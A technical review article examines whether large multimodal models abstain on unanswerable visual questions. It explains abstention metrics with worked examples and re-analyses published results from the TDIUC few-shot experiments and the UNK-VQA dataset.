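# Do large multimodal models abstain from unanswerable visual questions? Evidence from zero-shot and few-shot tests

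## What it means for a model to abstain on a visual question, and how abstention is scored

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about a picture in words. Most systems used for it today are large multimodal models (LMMs), which combine a language model with an image encoder so that they can take images and text as input and reply in text. A question is unanswerable when the picture does not support any one answer, for example because the object in question is missing or the question is based on a mistake. The model should then abstain, which means withholding an answer and preferably explaining why. Models that fail to abstain usually make up a fluent answer.

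In an example photograph, a brown dog stands on a beach with a red ball in its mouth. There is a lighthouse behind the dog, and there are no people.

| Question | A reply that answers | A reply that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| What is the dog carrying? (answerable) | "A red ball." | "I can't tell from this picture." |
| What colour is the child's hat? (absent object) | "Blue." | "There is no child in the picture." |
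| Why is the dog lying down? (false premise) | "It is tired from playing." | "The dog is standing up." |

Abstaining on the ball question is a mistake, called over-refusal. Any direct answer to the hat question or the lying-down question is also a mistake. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-only models, counts a reply as an abstention if it points out what is unanswerable in the prompt, so the good replies to these two questions qualify even though neither contains the words "I don't know". Strictly, the hat question also has a false premise, since it assumes a child is present. But a model can catch that by checking whether a child is there, while the lying-down question requires checking what a visible dog is doing.

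A question can be answerable even when the object it asks about is missing from the image. If there is no child in a beach photo, the answer to "Is there a child on the beach?" is no. In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) made a dataset by altering ordinary questions and images. They left out yes/no questions because the alteration would often just change the answer from yes to no.

The problem arose in practice with VizWiz, a phone application that from 2011 let blind people photograph something, record a spoken question about it and get an answer, often from paid crowd workers. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned 31,173 of these questions into a public dataset and collected ten new answers to each. Workers could also reply that the image was too poor or that it did not contain the answer, and for 28.63% of the questions at least half of the ten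 workers gave one of these replies. Examples include "When is the expiration date?" and "What type of pills are these?" The person asking could not see whether the photograph showed the label, and cannot check the reply either.

Many questions in VizWiz are unanswerable because the photograph is poor. A classifier given only the image detected unanswerable questions with an average precision of 64 out of 100, compared with 71.7 when it was also given the question. Many later datasets pair clear photographs with questions that do not fit them, so poor image quality no longer signals that a question is unanswerable.

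### How the models are built, prompted and trained

Developers usually build an LMM from existing parts. In LLaVA, an open model used in several of these experiments, an image encoder called CLIP turns patches of an image into vectors. A linear layer converts those vectors into the form the language model takes as input, and the language model then writes its reply one piece of text at a time.

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the picture and the question without any solved examples. In few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, the prompt shows some solved examples before the new question, but the model itself does not change. Abstention can be the correct reply to some of these examples, and experimenters vary the mix of answerable and unanswerable ones.

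Instruction tuning and abstention training both change the model. Instruction tuning trains it on many tasks written as instructions with example replies, so that it follows requests. Abstention training adds unanswerable questions for which abstaining is the right response. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text-only research, reports that models trained this way can start to decline questions they could have answered.

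### Three reasons to decline

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge, or human values such as safety. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates these with pairs of text questions that differ in one element. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous until someone adds "2006". A question about the author of a novel is beyond the model's knowledge if the novel does not exist. A request for a tutorial becomes a safety matter when the subject changes from meal plans to picking a front-door lock.

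A model might not answer a question about the beach photograph for the same three reasons. The evidence for the colour of the child's hat is missing from the photograph, and further learning wouldn't supply it. "When was this lighthouse built?" may expose a gap in knowledge, since someone who recognised the lighthouse could give the year. "How do I break into the lighthouse unseen?" may lead a model to refuse for safety reasons.

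Research on unanswerable visual questions is about missing evidence, but a plain count of refusals also includes those made for other reasons. If a model responded to the hat question by citing children's privacy, the count would credit the refusal even though the reply doesn't show that the model noticed there was no child in the image. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels refusals as evidence-based, safety-based or generic, where a generic refusal cites neither missing evidence nor safety.

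Unanswerable questions are harder to separate from questions that the person or model lacks the knowledge to answer. Guo and colleagues let their annotators mark a question as unanswerable because it required "higher-level knowledge", but this arguably depends on who or what is answering. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use a clearer test. A question is answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and unanswerable otherwise, including when several competing answers are equally defensible.

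### Selective prediction

An older way to make a model abstain puts the decision in a separate component. The idea goes back to character recognition in the 1950s, and Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought it to questions about images. A model f produces an answer f(x) for an input x, which is an image with a question. A selector g decides whether to release that answer:

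- if g(x) = 1, the system outputs f(x);
- if g(x) = 0, the system abstains.

The selector usually works from a confidence score between 0 and 1. It sets g(x) = 1 when the score reaches a threshold γ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

- coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions;
- risk = errors among the answered questions ÷ questions answered.

Suppose that with a high threshold a system answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets one wrong. Its coverage is 20% and its risk is 5%. With a lower threshold it answers 60 and gets 12 wrong, so coverage rises to 60% and risk to 20%. Each threshold trades coverage against risk, and a better selector has lower risk at the same coverage.

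In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues tested CLIP-ViL, a visual question answering model of the generation before LMMs, which scored 70% on VQA v2, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs. With the probability of its top answer as the confidence score, the model could answer only 6.8% of the questions at 1% risk. They then trained a small network to predict how correct each answer was from the model's internal representations of image, question and answer, which raised coverage at the same risk to 15.6%. A perfect selector would have reached 65.7%, so the model answered most questions correctly, but neither confidence score reliably separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Higher accuracy also did not guarantee higher coverage. ViLBERT, 2.5 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL, answered slightly more questions at 1% risk when both used their own top probability.

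This work concerns a model's chance of being wrong, not whether the image contains an answer. The two overlap, and some of the questions on which the selectors abstained were ambiguous or unanswerable. But a selector abstains on a false-premise question only if the false premise happens to lower its score. In one example from Whitehead and colleagues, the trained network abstained on a false-premise question, while the rule based on the model's top probability accepted a wrong answer.

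### Three response formats

An LMM can abstain without a separate selector by writing that it cannot answer. Experimenters then have to determine from the text whether the model abstained, and they do this in three main ways.

Free text is the format closest to ordinary use. The model receives the image and the question, and if nothing in the prompt mentions declining, any abstention is spontaneous. The replies are harder to score, however. Kirichenko and colleagues used a second language model as a judge, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample, so small differences between models deserve some caution. Madhusudhan and colleagues searched replies for a list of phrases that signal abstention. Both methods must handle replies such as "I can't see a hat, but it is probably blue", which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. Suresh and colleagues count any reply that commits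 to an answer as an attempted answer, even if it also contains refusal language, and separately record that it contains both.

Guo and colleagues asked the model directly for a yes/no judgement, giving it a question followed by "is the above question answerable or unanswerable based on the image?" This is easy to score, but it measures only prompted judgement. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that a model can judge a question unanswerable yet answer it when simply asked the question.

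In multiple choice, the model picks a letter, and one option may be "unanswerable" or "none of the above". This tests whether the model chooses abstention over the other answers listed, but including the option also indicates that abstaining is allowed. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran their questions with and without such an option. Without it, the model can get an unanswerable question right only by giving a response that isn't on the list.

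Scores vary widely with the question format. Guo and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, an LMM, on the same dataset in three formats. It scored 54.8% on the yes/no judgement, 18.4% on multiple choice and 12.4% in free text. Guessing explains part of this spread, since random answers would score 50% in the yes/no format, 25% with four options and almost nothing in free text. The yes/no score is therefore less than five points above chance, even though it is far higher than the other two.

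### The scores, worked through for three invented models

A hypothetical test pairs each of 50 answerable questions with an unanswerable counterpart. Of three models tested, one always answers, one always abstains, and one distinguishes moderately well between the two kinds of question.

| Outcome | Always answers | Always abstains | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 40 | 0 | 36 |
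| Answerable, answered wrongly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Answerable, abstained | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 50 | 0 | 22 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 0 | 50 | 28 |

The common scores are all ratios of these counts.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions handled correctly: correct answers plus correct abstentions, divided by 100.
- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
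- Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.
- Abstention F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is high only if both are.
- Over-refusal is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.
- Dual accuracy, which Miyai and colleagues introduced for their benchmark, is the share of pairs in which the model answers the answerable member correctly and abstains on the other. Say that the discriminating model manages this for 20 of the 50 pairs.

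| Score | Always answers | Always abstains | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 64% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 50% | 78% |
| Abstention F1 | 0% | 67% | 65% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 100% | 16% |
| Dual accuracy | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Coverage | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Risk | 60% | undefined | 44% |

Recall ranks the always-abstaining model highest, even though it never gives a useful answer. F1 is meant to guard against this, but here it still puts that model narrowly ahead. Scoring over-refusal alone favours the model that always answers.

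Accuracy ranks the three models sensibly, but only because half of the questions are unanswerable. If the mix were 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones, and each model behaved as before, the model that always answers would score 72% and the discriminating model 70.4%. Dual accuracy avoids this weakness because every pair holds one question of each kind, and it gives zero to both of the models that don't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. However, it cannot exceed a model's accuracy on the answerable questions, so a low score may reflect poor visual perception as much as poor abstention.

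Madhusudhan and colleagues report accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, and include reference models that follow fixed rules. On their exam-style science questions, the reference model that never abstains got 60.6% of the answerable questions right and none of the unanswerable ones, while the one that always abstains got 0% and 100%. A plain average of the two accuracies would therefore rank always abstaining (50%) above never abstaining (30.3%).

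The value of abstaining depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Whitehead and colleagues account for this with a score called Effective Reliability, which gives up to one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer. At c = 1, the discriminating model earns 36 − 28 = 8 points over the 100 questions, the always-abstaining model 0 and the always-answering model −20. At c = 10, which does not seem high when someone is asking about pills, the discriminating model falls to −244 and the always-abstaining model scores best of the three.

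Papers define abstention recall differently. Kirichenko and colleagues, like He and Chen, compute it over the unanswerable questions, as above. Wen and colleagues also include in the denominator answerable questions that the model got wrong, because they think it should have abstained on those too. By their definition, the discriminating model's recall is 28 ÷ (28 + 22 + 6), or 50%, rather than 56%.

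## Questions unrelated to the picture: ten open models tested in 2023

*Beyond Task Performance* (Shukor et al., 2023) was the first broad test of few-shot prompting as a way to make LMMs abstain. Ten open models, with 3 to 80 billion parameters, were asked about things that were not in the picture, with varying numbers of solved examples in the prompt. The models abstained on few of these questions without full examples and on most of them with 32. All ten models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current LMMs. Later tests such as *Dr. No* (2026) also use subtler questions, such as those in which a single noun or attribute no longer fits the image. But the 2023 experiment is still the main early evidence that examples can teach abstention, and its published figures are detailed enough to check what the examples taught.

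### The models and the absurd questions

The ten models belong to two families, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, both open reproductions of DeepMind's closed model Flamingo. Their developers left the language model and image encoder unchanged and trained only the new layers that connect them. Because the training data included web pages that mix text with pictures, the models accept prompts with several images, which few-shot prompting requires. LLaVA and many other open models of the time accepted only one image.

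The questions came from TDIUC, a dataset of 1.65 million questions that Kafle and Kanan sorted into 12 types in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017). For the type called "absurd", they listed the objects absent from a photograph and then picked questions about those objects from elsewhere in the dataset, excluding yes/no and counting questions. "What colour is the child's hat?" would be absurd for the beach photograph but genuine for a photograph of a child in a hat.

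Shukor and colleagues sampled 8,000 questions, 22% of them absurd. The correct response to an absurd question was the keyword "doesnotapply", and the main score was abstention F1. They chose the solved examples at random, ran every experiment three times and averaged the results. The main experiment included no instruction about abstaining, so a model could learn the keyword only from the examples.

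Even the "zero-shot" prompts contained two examples, with their images removed. This convention comes from Flamingo, and Hugging Face's *idefics-9b-instruct* model card describes it as a hint about the expected format. If one of the two examples was absurd, the prompt included the keyword "doesnotapply". Otherwise, a model would be unlikely to produce that keyword, and a reply such as "there is no child" would not match it.

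The test is also limited to questions that have nothing to do with the picture. It leaves out questions that are relevant to the picture but can't be answered from it, such as what the expiry date is on a packet photographed from the wrong side.

### Low scores without examples, higher scores with 32

These are the abstention F1 scores, in percent, for the four nine-billion-parameter models: two versions of OpenFlamingo-9B, IDEFICS-9B, and an instruction-tuned variant of IDEFICS-9B.

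| Model | "Zero-shot" | 4 examples | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B v1 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 43.9 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B v2 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 26.9 | 32.0 | 47.5 | 60.2 | 67.5 |
| IDEFICS-9B instruct | not tabulated | 29.9 | 46.2 | 61.2 | 72.8 |

With 22% absurd questions, a model that always abstained would get an F1 score of 36%. All the zero-shot and four-example scores in the table are below that, partly because F1 favours indiscriminate abstention. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that LLaVA did nearly this, rejecting 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also calling almost every answerable question unanswerable. A model that never abstained would be 78% accurate at telling absurd questions from genuine ones. IDEFICS-9B was 73.9% accurate zero-shot and 81.8% with 32 examples, so its best result was less than four points better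 than never abstaining.

Shukor and colleagues call even the best F1 score low. They also note that models with higher overall accuracy tended to abstain better, but some of that correlation is automatic because overall accuracy counts correct abstentions. For example, IDEFICS-9B gained 19 points of overall accuracy between zero-shot and 32 examples, and about 14 of those points came from correctly abstaining on more of the absurd questions.

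Combining F1 with the accuracy at telling absurd from genuine questions gives both abstention recall and over-refusal, which F1 alone does not show. If E is the share of questions on which the model makes the wrong choice between answering and abstaining, and F is the F1 score, correct abstentions make up FE ÷ [2(1 − F)] of all questions. For IDEFICS-9B with 32 examples, E is 0.1825 and F is 0.6745, which gives 18.9%. As 22% of the questions were absurd, recall was 86%. The model answered the remaining absurd questions, which made up 3.1% of all questions. The rest of its errors, 15.2% of all questions, were false abstentions, so it abstained on 19% of the genuine questions. These rates are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs.

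| Examples in prompt | IDEFICS-9B: recall | IDEFICS-9B: over-refusal | Instruct: recall | Instruct: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| 8 | 47% | 14% | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 67% | 16% | 51% | 4% |
| 32 | 86% | 19% | 71% | 7% |

The instruction-tuned model caught fewer absurd questions than the base model at every number of examples. Its F1 was slightly lower than the base model's at 4 and 8 examples, about the same at 16, and higher at 32 because it abstained far less often on genuine questions.

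Shukor and colleagues credit the gain to instruction tuning that also changes the language model's own parameters. The comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction data from the effect of changing those parameters, because Hugging Face unfroze the whole model when training it on a new mixture of image dialogues, question-answering datasets and text-only chat. The "instruct" versions of OpenFlamingo don't separate the two effects either, since their developers tuned only the language model, on text, before attaching the image encoder.

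The paper's other two explanations, larger models and better training data, have similar problems. The size comparison is between OpenFlamingo models built on different language models. Version 2 of OpenFlamingo-9B was trained on about twelve times as many samples as version 1, but scored more than seven points lower when given 32 examples. The two versions also use different language models, LLaMA in version 1 and MPT in version 2, so the lower score does not show that more data hurts.

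### Learning the keyword or recognising absurdity

Random examples do not always include an absurd one. If 22% of questions are absurd, the chance that N random examples contain none is 0.78 to the power N:

| Examples in prompt | Chance that none is absurd | Average number of absurd examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (text-only, "zero-shot") | 61% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2% | 3.5 |
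| 32 | 0.04% | 7.0 |

How much this matters depends on whether the experimenters drew new examples for each test question or reused one set. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, drew new ones for each question, and Shukor and colleagues say they followed the standard method. Their results are consistent with drawing new examples each time. With four examples, the standard deviation of F1 across the three runs was only 0.2 points for IDEFICS-9B and 1.1 for OpenFlamingo-9B v2. If each run had reused a single set of four examples, about a third of the runs would have had no keyword, and the scores would have varied widely.

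More than a third of the four-example prompts did not include the keyword, so a model had no way to learn it. This limits recall to about 63% with four examples and 86% with eight, however well the model recognises absurd questions. Part of the early gain therefore comes from the keyword appearing in more prompts. In *VL-ICL Bench*, Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales similarly find that examples in ordinary visual question answering mainly teach the style and format of the answer.

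The keyword does not account for all of the gain. Between 16 and 32 examples, the share of prompts that contain it rises only from 98% to almost 100%, while the recall of IDEFICS-9B rises from 67% to 86%. With four examples, 63% of prompts included an absurd example. If the model never produces the keyword without having seen it, all its abstentions came from those prompts, where its recall would have been about 43% and its over-refusal about 19%. With 32 examples, recall was twice as high, at 86%, and over-refusal was the same, at 19%, so the model had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

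But the model may have identified absurd questions without looking at the picture. Absurd questions in TDIUC never ask whether an object is present or how many there are, and those two types make up about half of the dataset. A rule that ignores the image and abstains on all questions except those two types would catch every absurd question and score an F1 of about 61%. With 32 examples, OpenFlamingo-9B v2 scored below this rule, while version 1 scored three points above it, IDEFICS-9B six points above and the instruct model almost twelve. A prompt with seven absurd examples and 25 genuine ones may well reveal some of this pattern.

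Kafle and Kanan had already shown that a model can identify most absurd questions without seeing the picture. They trained a simple classifier on the questions alone, and it labelled 96.7% of the absurd ones correctly. When the same questions appeared with pictures they fit, it answered only 6.8% correctly, because it had learned to reject the wording wherever it occurred. One of their stronger models, which also saw the image, scored 83.4% on the absurd questions and 62.4% on the same questions with fitting pictures. The second score is the useful one because the wording is identical in both cases, so a model must use the picture to decide whether to answer. Shukor and colleagues do not report this score for their models.

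IDEFICS-9B may have used more than the question type. If it had applied the rule above to a random 86% of the eligible questions, its recall would have been the same, but its over-refusal rate would have been 31% instead of 19%. Finer cues in the wording could explain some of this difference. Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, later studied few-shot prompting in the same model families across many tasks and found that it works mainly through the text, with little or no influence from the images. I expect the same is true of at least part of the gain on TDIUC.

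### Stating the keyword, and asking twice

Shukor and colleagues also tried giving OpenFlamingo-9B v1 the keyword directly. They opened the prompt with an instruction to give short answers and to reply "doesnotapply" if the model did not know the answer or the question was not relevant to the image. F1 rose from 25.6% to 32.2% zero-shot, from 31.0% to 38.3% with four examples and from 43.9% to 48.3% with eight. The instruction made no real difference with 16 or 32 examples, which would make sense if it mainly gave the model information it could also get from the examples.

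The zero-shot result also shows that the lack of a keyword can explain only part of the model's failure to abstain. When every prompt included the keyword, the model still caught only about 28% of absurd questions, up from 21%. However, a base model is not trained to follow instructions, so it may not have treated the sentence containing the keyword as a rule. With four examples, the instruction raised recall from about 33% to 53%, but it also raised over-refusal from 22% to 35%, and accuracy at telling absurd from genuine questions fell by five points.

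They then tried changing the form of the examples. In self-correcting prompting, the model first answers the question, then receives a second prompt, with its own solved examples, about whether the question can be answered from the image. If it replies "no", the keyword replaces its first answer. In multitask prompting, each example contains both an answer and a judgement of whether the question is relevant to the image. Chain-of-hindsight prompting shows a good and a bad response side by side, but they used it only to improve the models' explanations and did not test it on abstention.

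| Model | Ordinary, 4 examples | Self-correcting, 4 | Multitask, 4 | Ordinary, 32 examples | Self-correcting, 32 | Multitask, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B v1 | 31.0 | 41.6 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B v2 | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 32.0 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| IDEFICS-9B instruct | 29.9 | – | 35.4 | 72.8 | – | 68.4 |

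The self-correction columns have no F1 score for the instruct model, which tended to answer the original question when the second prompt asked for a judgement. For the other three models, self-correction added 11 to 14 points with four examples and 1 to 4 points with 32 examples. It probably helped most when examples were few because the second step needs only a "yes" or "no", so the model doesn't have to produce the keyword.

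It also helped by making the models abstain more, because the second step can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse. With four examples, it raised the recall of IDEFICS-9B from 27% to 55%, but it also raised over-refusal from 12% to 28%. In one failure, a model was asked what a rack was made of and answered "wood" when the right answer was "metal". The second step replaced that answer with an abstention, which was equally wrong.

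The models were not very good at the separate judgement. In another version, IDEFICS-9B had four examples for its first answer and 32 for the yes/no step, and the two steps together caught 51% of absurd questions, compared with 86% for ordinary prompting with 32 examples. Both OpenFlamingo models showed a gap in the same direction. He and Chen later found that a model can judge a question unanswerable and still answer it. Here, however, the models did worse when asked for the judgement. The wording of the second prompt may be the cause, and Shukor and colleagues suggest that a better-adapted prompt would fix the instruct model's failure.

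Multitask prompting gave smaller gains, of two to six points with four examples. With 32 examples, it raised OpenFlamingo-9B v2's score by almost three points and lowered the instruct model's by more than four. The two replies sometimes contradicted each other, as when a model wrote "doesnotapply" and then called the question relevant.

### More examples, more invented objects

In the same paper, Shukor and colleagues asked the models to describe everyday photographs and measured the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image. For OpenFlamingo-9B v2, this share fell from 7.2% zero-shot to 5.0% with four examples, then rose to 6.9% with eight, 8.0% with 16 and 9.0% with 32. Between four and 32 examples, the captions also became more similar to those written by people. Adding examples made this model better at abstaining from questions about absent objects but, beyond four,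 more likely to mention absent objects in its captions.

One possible reason is that about a fifth of the TDIUC examples demonstrate abstention, while a sample caption shows what to mention but not what to leave out. Long prompts also differ from the training data. The web pages used to train OpenFlamingo had a median of two images each, according to Gao and colleagues, while a prompt with 32 examples has 33 images.

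Among the nine-billion-parameter models, only OpenFlamingo-9B v2 clearly supports the paper's conclusion that examples amplify hallucination. As the number of examples increased from four to 32, the share rose from 13.5% to 14.1% for OpenFlamingo-9B v1 and from 9.4% to 9.6% for IDEFICS-9B, and stayed just under 4% for the instruct model.

The two text-only examples in the "zero-shot" prompts had a much larger effect on IDEFICS-9B. With them, 31.4% of its captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 5.0% without any examples.

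## Altered questions and altered images: the UNK-VQA experiments

A model could reject most of the absurd questions in TDIUC from their wording alone. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this in UNK-VQA by changing only one thing about an ordinary question or its photograph. Researchers have since used the dataset to test models, from OpenFlamingo in 2023 to Qwen3.5 in November 2026.

About 55% of the altered questions are unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would be right about 55% of the time. Most of the scores below are at or under that level, including some from models trained on the dataset.

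### One question, five alterations

Guo and colleagues altered existing items from VQA v2 rather than commissioning new questions, because writing unanswerable questions is slow and people tend to produce irrelevant ones that a model can spot easily.

Take the beach photograph again, with the question "What colour is the ball?" and the answer "red". The five alterations would work like this:

| Alteration | Altered item | Why there is no single answer |
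|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | "What colour is the bat?" | The photograph shows no bat. |
| Negation | "What colour is the ball not?" | Every colour except red is right. |
| Image replacement | The original question, with a photograph of another dog on another beach | The new photograph shows no ball. |
| Object masking | The original question, with the ball blacked out | The mask hides the colour. |
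| Copy-move | The original question, with a patch of sand pasted over the ball | The ball has disappeared. |

For word replacement, a program picked a noun and swapped it for one of its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words used in similar contexts close together. In one of the paper's examples, "bridge" became "tunnel". Many such swaps produce questions that nobody would ask, and a model could reject those for their oddness. Guo and colleagues therefore scored every question Q with GPT-2 Large, a small language model:

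LM(Q) = −Σ log p(word | earlier words)

They kept an altered question Q′ only if LM(Q′) − LM(Q) was at most 0.4. With natural logarithms, this means GPT-2 had to assign the new question at least about two-thirds of the old one's probability, since e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67.

The program used grammatical rules for negation, either negating a verb or auxiliary or removing an existing "not" or "never". A language model again filtered out clumsy results.

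A random replacement image would be too easy to detect, so Guo and colleagues used CLIP to find the 50 images most similar to the original. They then ranked these by an overlap score, preferring the lowest:

s = α × |O ∩ O′| ÷ |O′| + |C ∩ O′| ÷ |O′|

Here O is the set of objects in the original image, O′ the set in the candidate, C the nouns in the question and answer, and α a weight. Suppose the original shows a dog, a ball and a lighthouse. A candidate with a dog, a ball and a boat scores 2α/3 + 1/3, because it contains the ball. A candidate with a dog, a kite and a boat would be the better replacement because it has a lower score, α/3.

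The last two alterations cover an object that the question or answer mentions, either with black pixels or with a rescaled patch from elsewhere in the image. This doesn't always remove the evidence. In two of the paper's examples, BLIP, a smaller model from 2022, gave almost the original answer after the change: "stop" instead of "stop all way", and "bananas" instead of "banana". BLIP may have guessed, or the rest of the picture may still have contained enough information to infer the answer.

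### How crowd workers labelled the results

Because an altered question may still have an answer, Guo and colleagues had more than 4,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label the items. At least three workers judged each item, and the majority judgment determined its label. Workers first saw some unanswerable questions with explanations, then judged a new item and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The most common rating was 4. Workers who thought the question was answerable chose among the original answer, BLIP's answer to the altered item, and a random answer to a similar question.

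Nearly half of the alterations left the question answerable. He and Chen give the counts for a sample of 11,036 items:

| Alteration | Items | Share of sample | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4,936 | 45% | 51% |
| Image replacement | 3,522 | 32% | 57% |
| Negation | 959 | 9% | 55% |
| Copy-move | 812 | 7% | 55% |
| Object masking | 807 | 7% | 61% |
| All | 11,036 | 100% | 54% |

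The filtering seems to have worked. When He and Chen trained a probe to predict answerability from the question alone, it was 54.0% accurate, no better than always predicting "unanswerable". A probe given only the image did no better.

Workers who judged a question unanswerable also had to say why. Guo and colleagues offered four reasons, and Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, counted how often each one applied to 5,000 unanswerable items:

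| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| It is difficult to understand | 34.9% |
| It requires higher-level knowledge | 23.4% |
| The image lacks important concepts or information | 22.6% |
| It has multiple plausible answers | 19.2% |

Missing information accounts for less than a quarter. The figures depend somewhat on the sample. Each alteration supplied a fifth of the items, so negation has more than twice its usual weight. The categories also overlap, since a worker could reasonably have called a question about a blacked-out object difficult to understand.

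Some questions are unanswerable because they have several equally good answers, and negated questions are the clearest case. If a photograph shows a red ball and someone asks what colour the ball is not, the image contains all the relevant evidence, and "blue", "green" and "purple" are all correct. A model that replies "blue" has said something true, whereas it would be guessing if it gave the same reply with the ball blacked out. A low score on negated questions therefore doesn't show that a model invents things. Some negated questions do have a single answer, such as "Which dog is not running?" when one of two dogs is standing still.

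The size of the dataset is unclear. Guo and colleagues describe 10,000 items, with 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Kim and colleagues found 99,996 items in the released files and drew a balanced subset of 10,000. He and Chen ran their main tests on 9,832 items. Score differences of a point or two between papers may therefore come from the choice of items.

### Zero-shot scores and what a constant reply would earn

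Guo and colleagues first tested four open models from 2023. OpenFlamingo is the base model from the TDIUC experiment, Otter is a similar model trained further to follow examples in a prompt, and InstructBLIP is an instruction-tuned model that they tested in two sizes. The tests used all three response formats. One of the four multiple-choice options was always "unanswerable", and the free-text prompt contained only the question.

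| Model or rule | Judgement | Four options | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter 7B | 40.9% | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| OpenFlamingo 7B | 31.5% | 26.5% | 2.3% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 44.0% | 22.4% | 10.9% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 54.8% | 18.4% | 12.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | about 0% |
| Always "unanswerable" | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Never abstains, otherwise perfect | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% |

The last two rows depend on an inference about the test set. An older model in the same paper, UpDn, scored 45.17% with each of two methods of abstaining. The identical scores suggest that it called every question answerable both times, which would make 45.17% of the test questions answerable and 54.83% unanswerable. He and Chen's counts give a similar answerable share, 45.7%.

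InstructBLIP 13B scored 54.82% at judging whether questions were answerable, 0.01 percentage points from what it would get by calling every question unanswerable. The 7B version scored 44.0%, close to what it would get by calling every question answerable. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger language model, but the scores would look the same if the 13B model tended to call questions unanswerable and the 7B model tended to call them answerable, whatever the question.

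On multiple choice, three of the four models scored below random guessing, as would be expected if they ignored the "unanswerable" option and picked a plausible answer. Among the answerable questions, BLIP's answer was right for 43.6% and the original answer for 35.7%. Always picking BLIP's answer would therefore give an overall score of about 20%, and always picking the original answer about 16%.

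Failures to abstain alone can't explain how low the free-text scores are. A model that never abstained could still score 45% by answering every answerable question correctly, and none of the four models came near that. Guo and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models may give long replies, which automatic scoring handles badly. The scores therefore reflect wrong answers and correct answers that the scoring failed to recognise, as well as failures to abstain.

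### Few-shot prompting and the collapse of Otter

Guo and colleagues report that solved examples helped in most of their experiments. Among the published results, OpenFlamingo's free-text score rose the most, from 2.3% without examples to 45.3% with one, 54.8% with three and 54.6% with five. The score with three examples (54.79% before rounding) is again almost exactly the share of unanswerable questions. OpenFlamingo most likely picked up the word "unanswerable" from the examples and then answered nearly every question with it. Otter's free-text score rose only from 8.7% to 12.8%.

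In the judgement format, Otter's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 7.2% when it was given one answerable and four unanswerable examples. Random guessing would score 50%, so poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain a score of 7%. Guo and colleagues found that Otter had largely stopped using the two permitted words. The share of replies containing neither a clear "answerable" nor a clear "unanswerable" rose from 10.4% to 85.3%.

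Dividing accuracy by the share of replies in the right format gives the accuracy of those replies alone. This assumes that every reply in another format counted as wrong, which the figures suggest but the paper does not state.

| Examples: answerable + unanswerable | Accuracy | Out of format | Accuracy of in-format replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 10.4% | 45.6% |
| 0 + 1 | 42.0% | 7.7% | 45.5% |
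| 1 + 2 | 13.6% | 72.1% | 48.7% |
| 0 + 3 | 35.2% | 23.2% | 45.8% |
| 3 + 0 | 34.6% | 23.1% | 45.0% |
| 1 + 4 | 7.2% | 85.3% | 49.0% |
| 0 + 5 | 28.1% | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| 5 + 0 | 28.3% | 37.3% | 45.1% |

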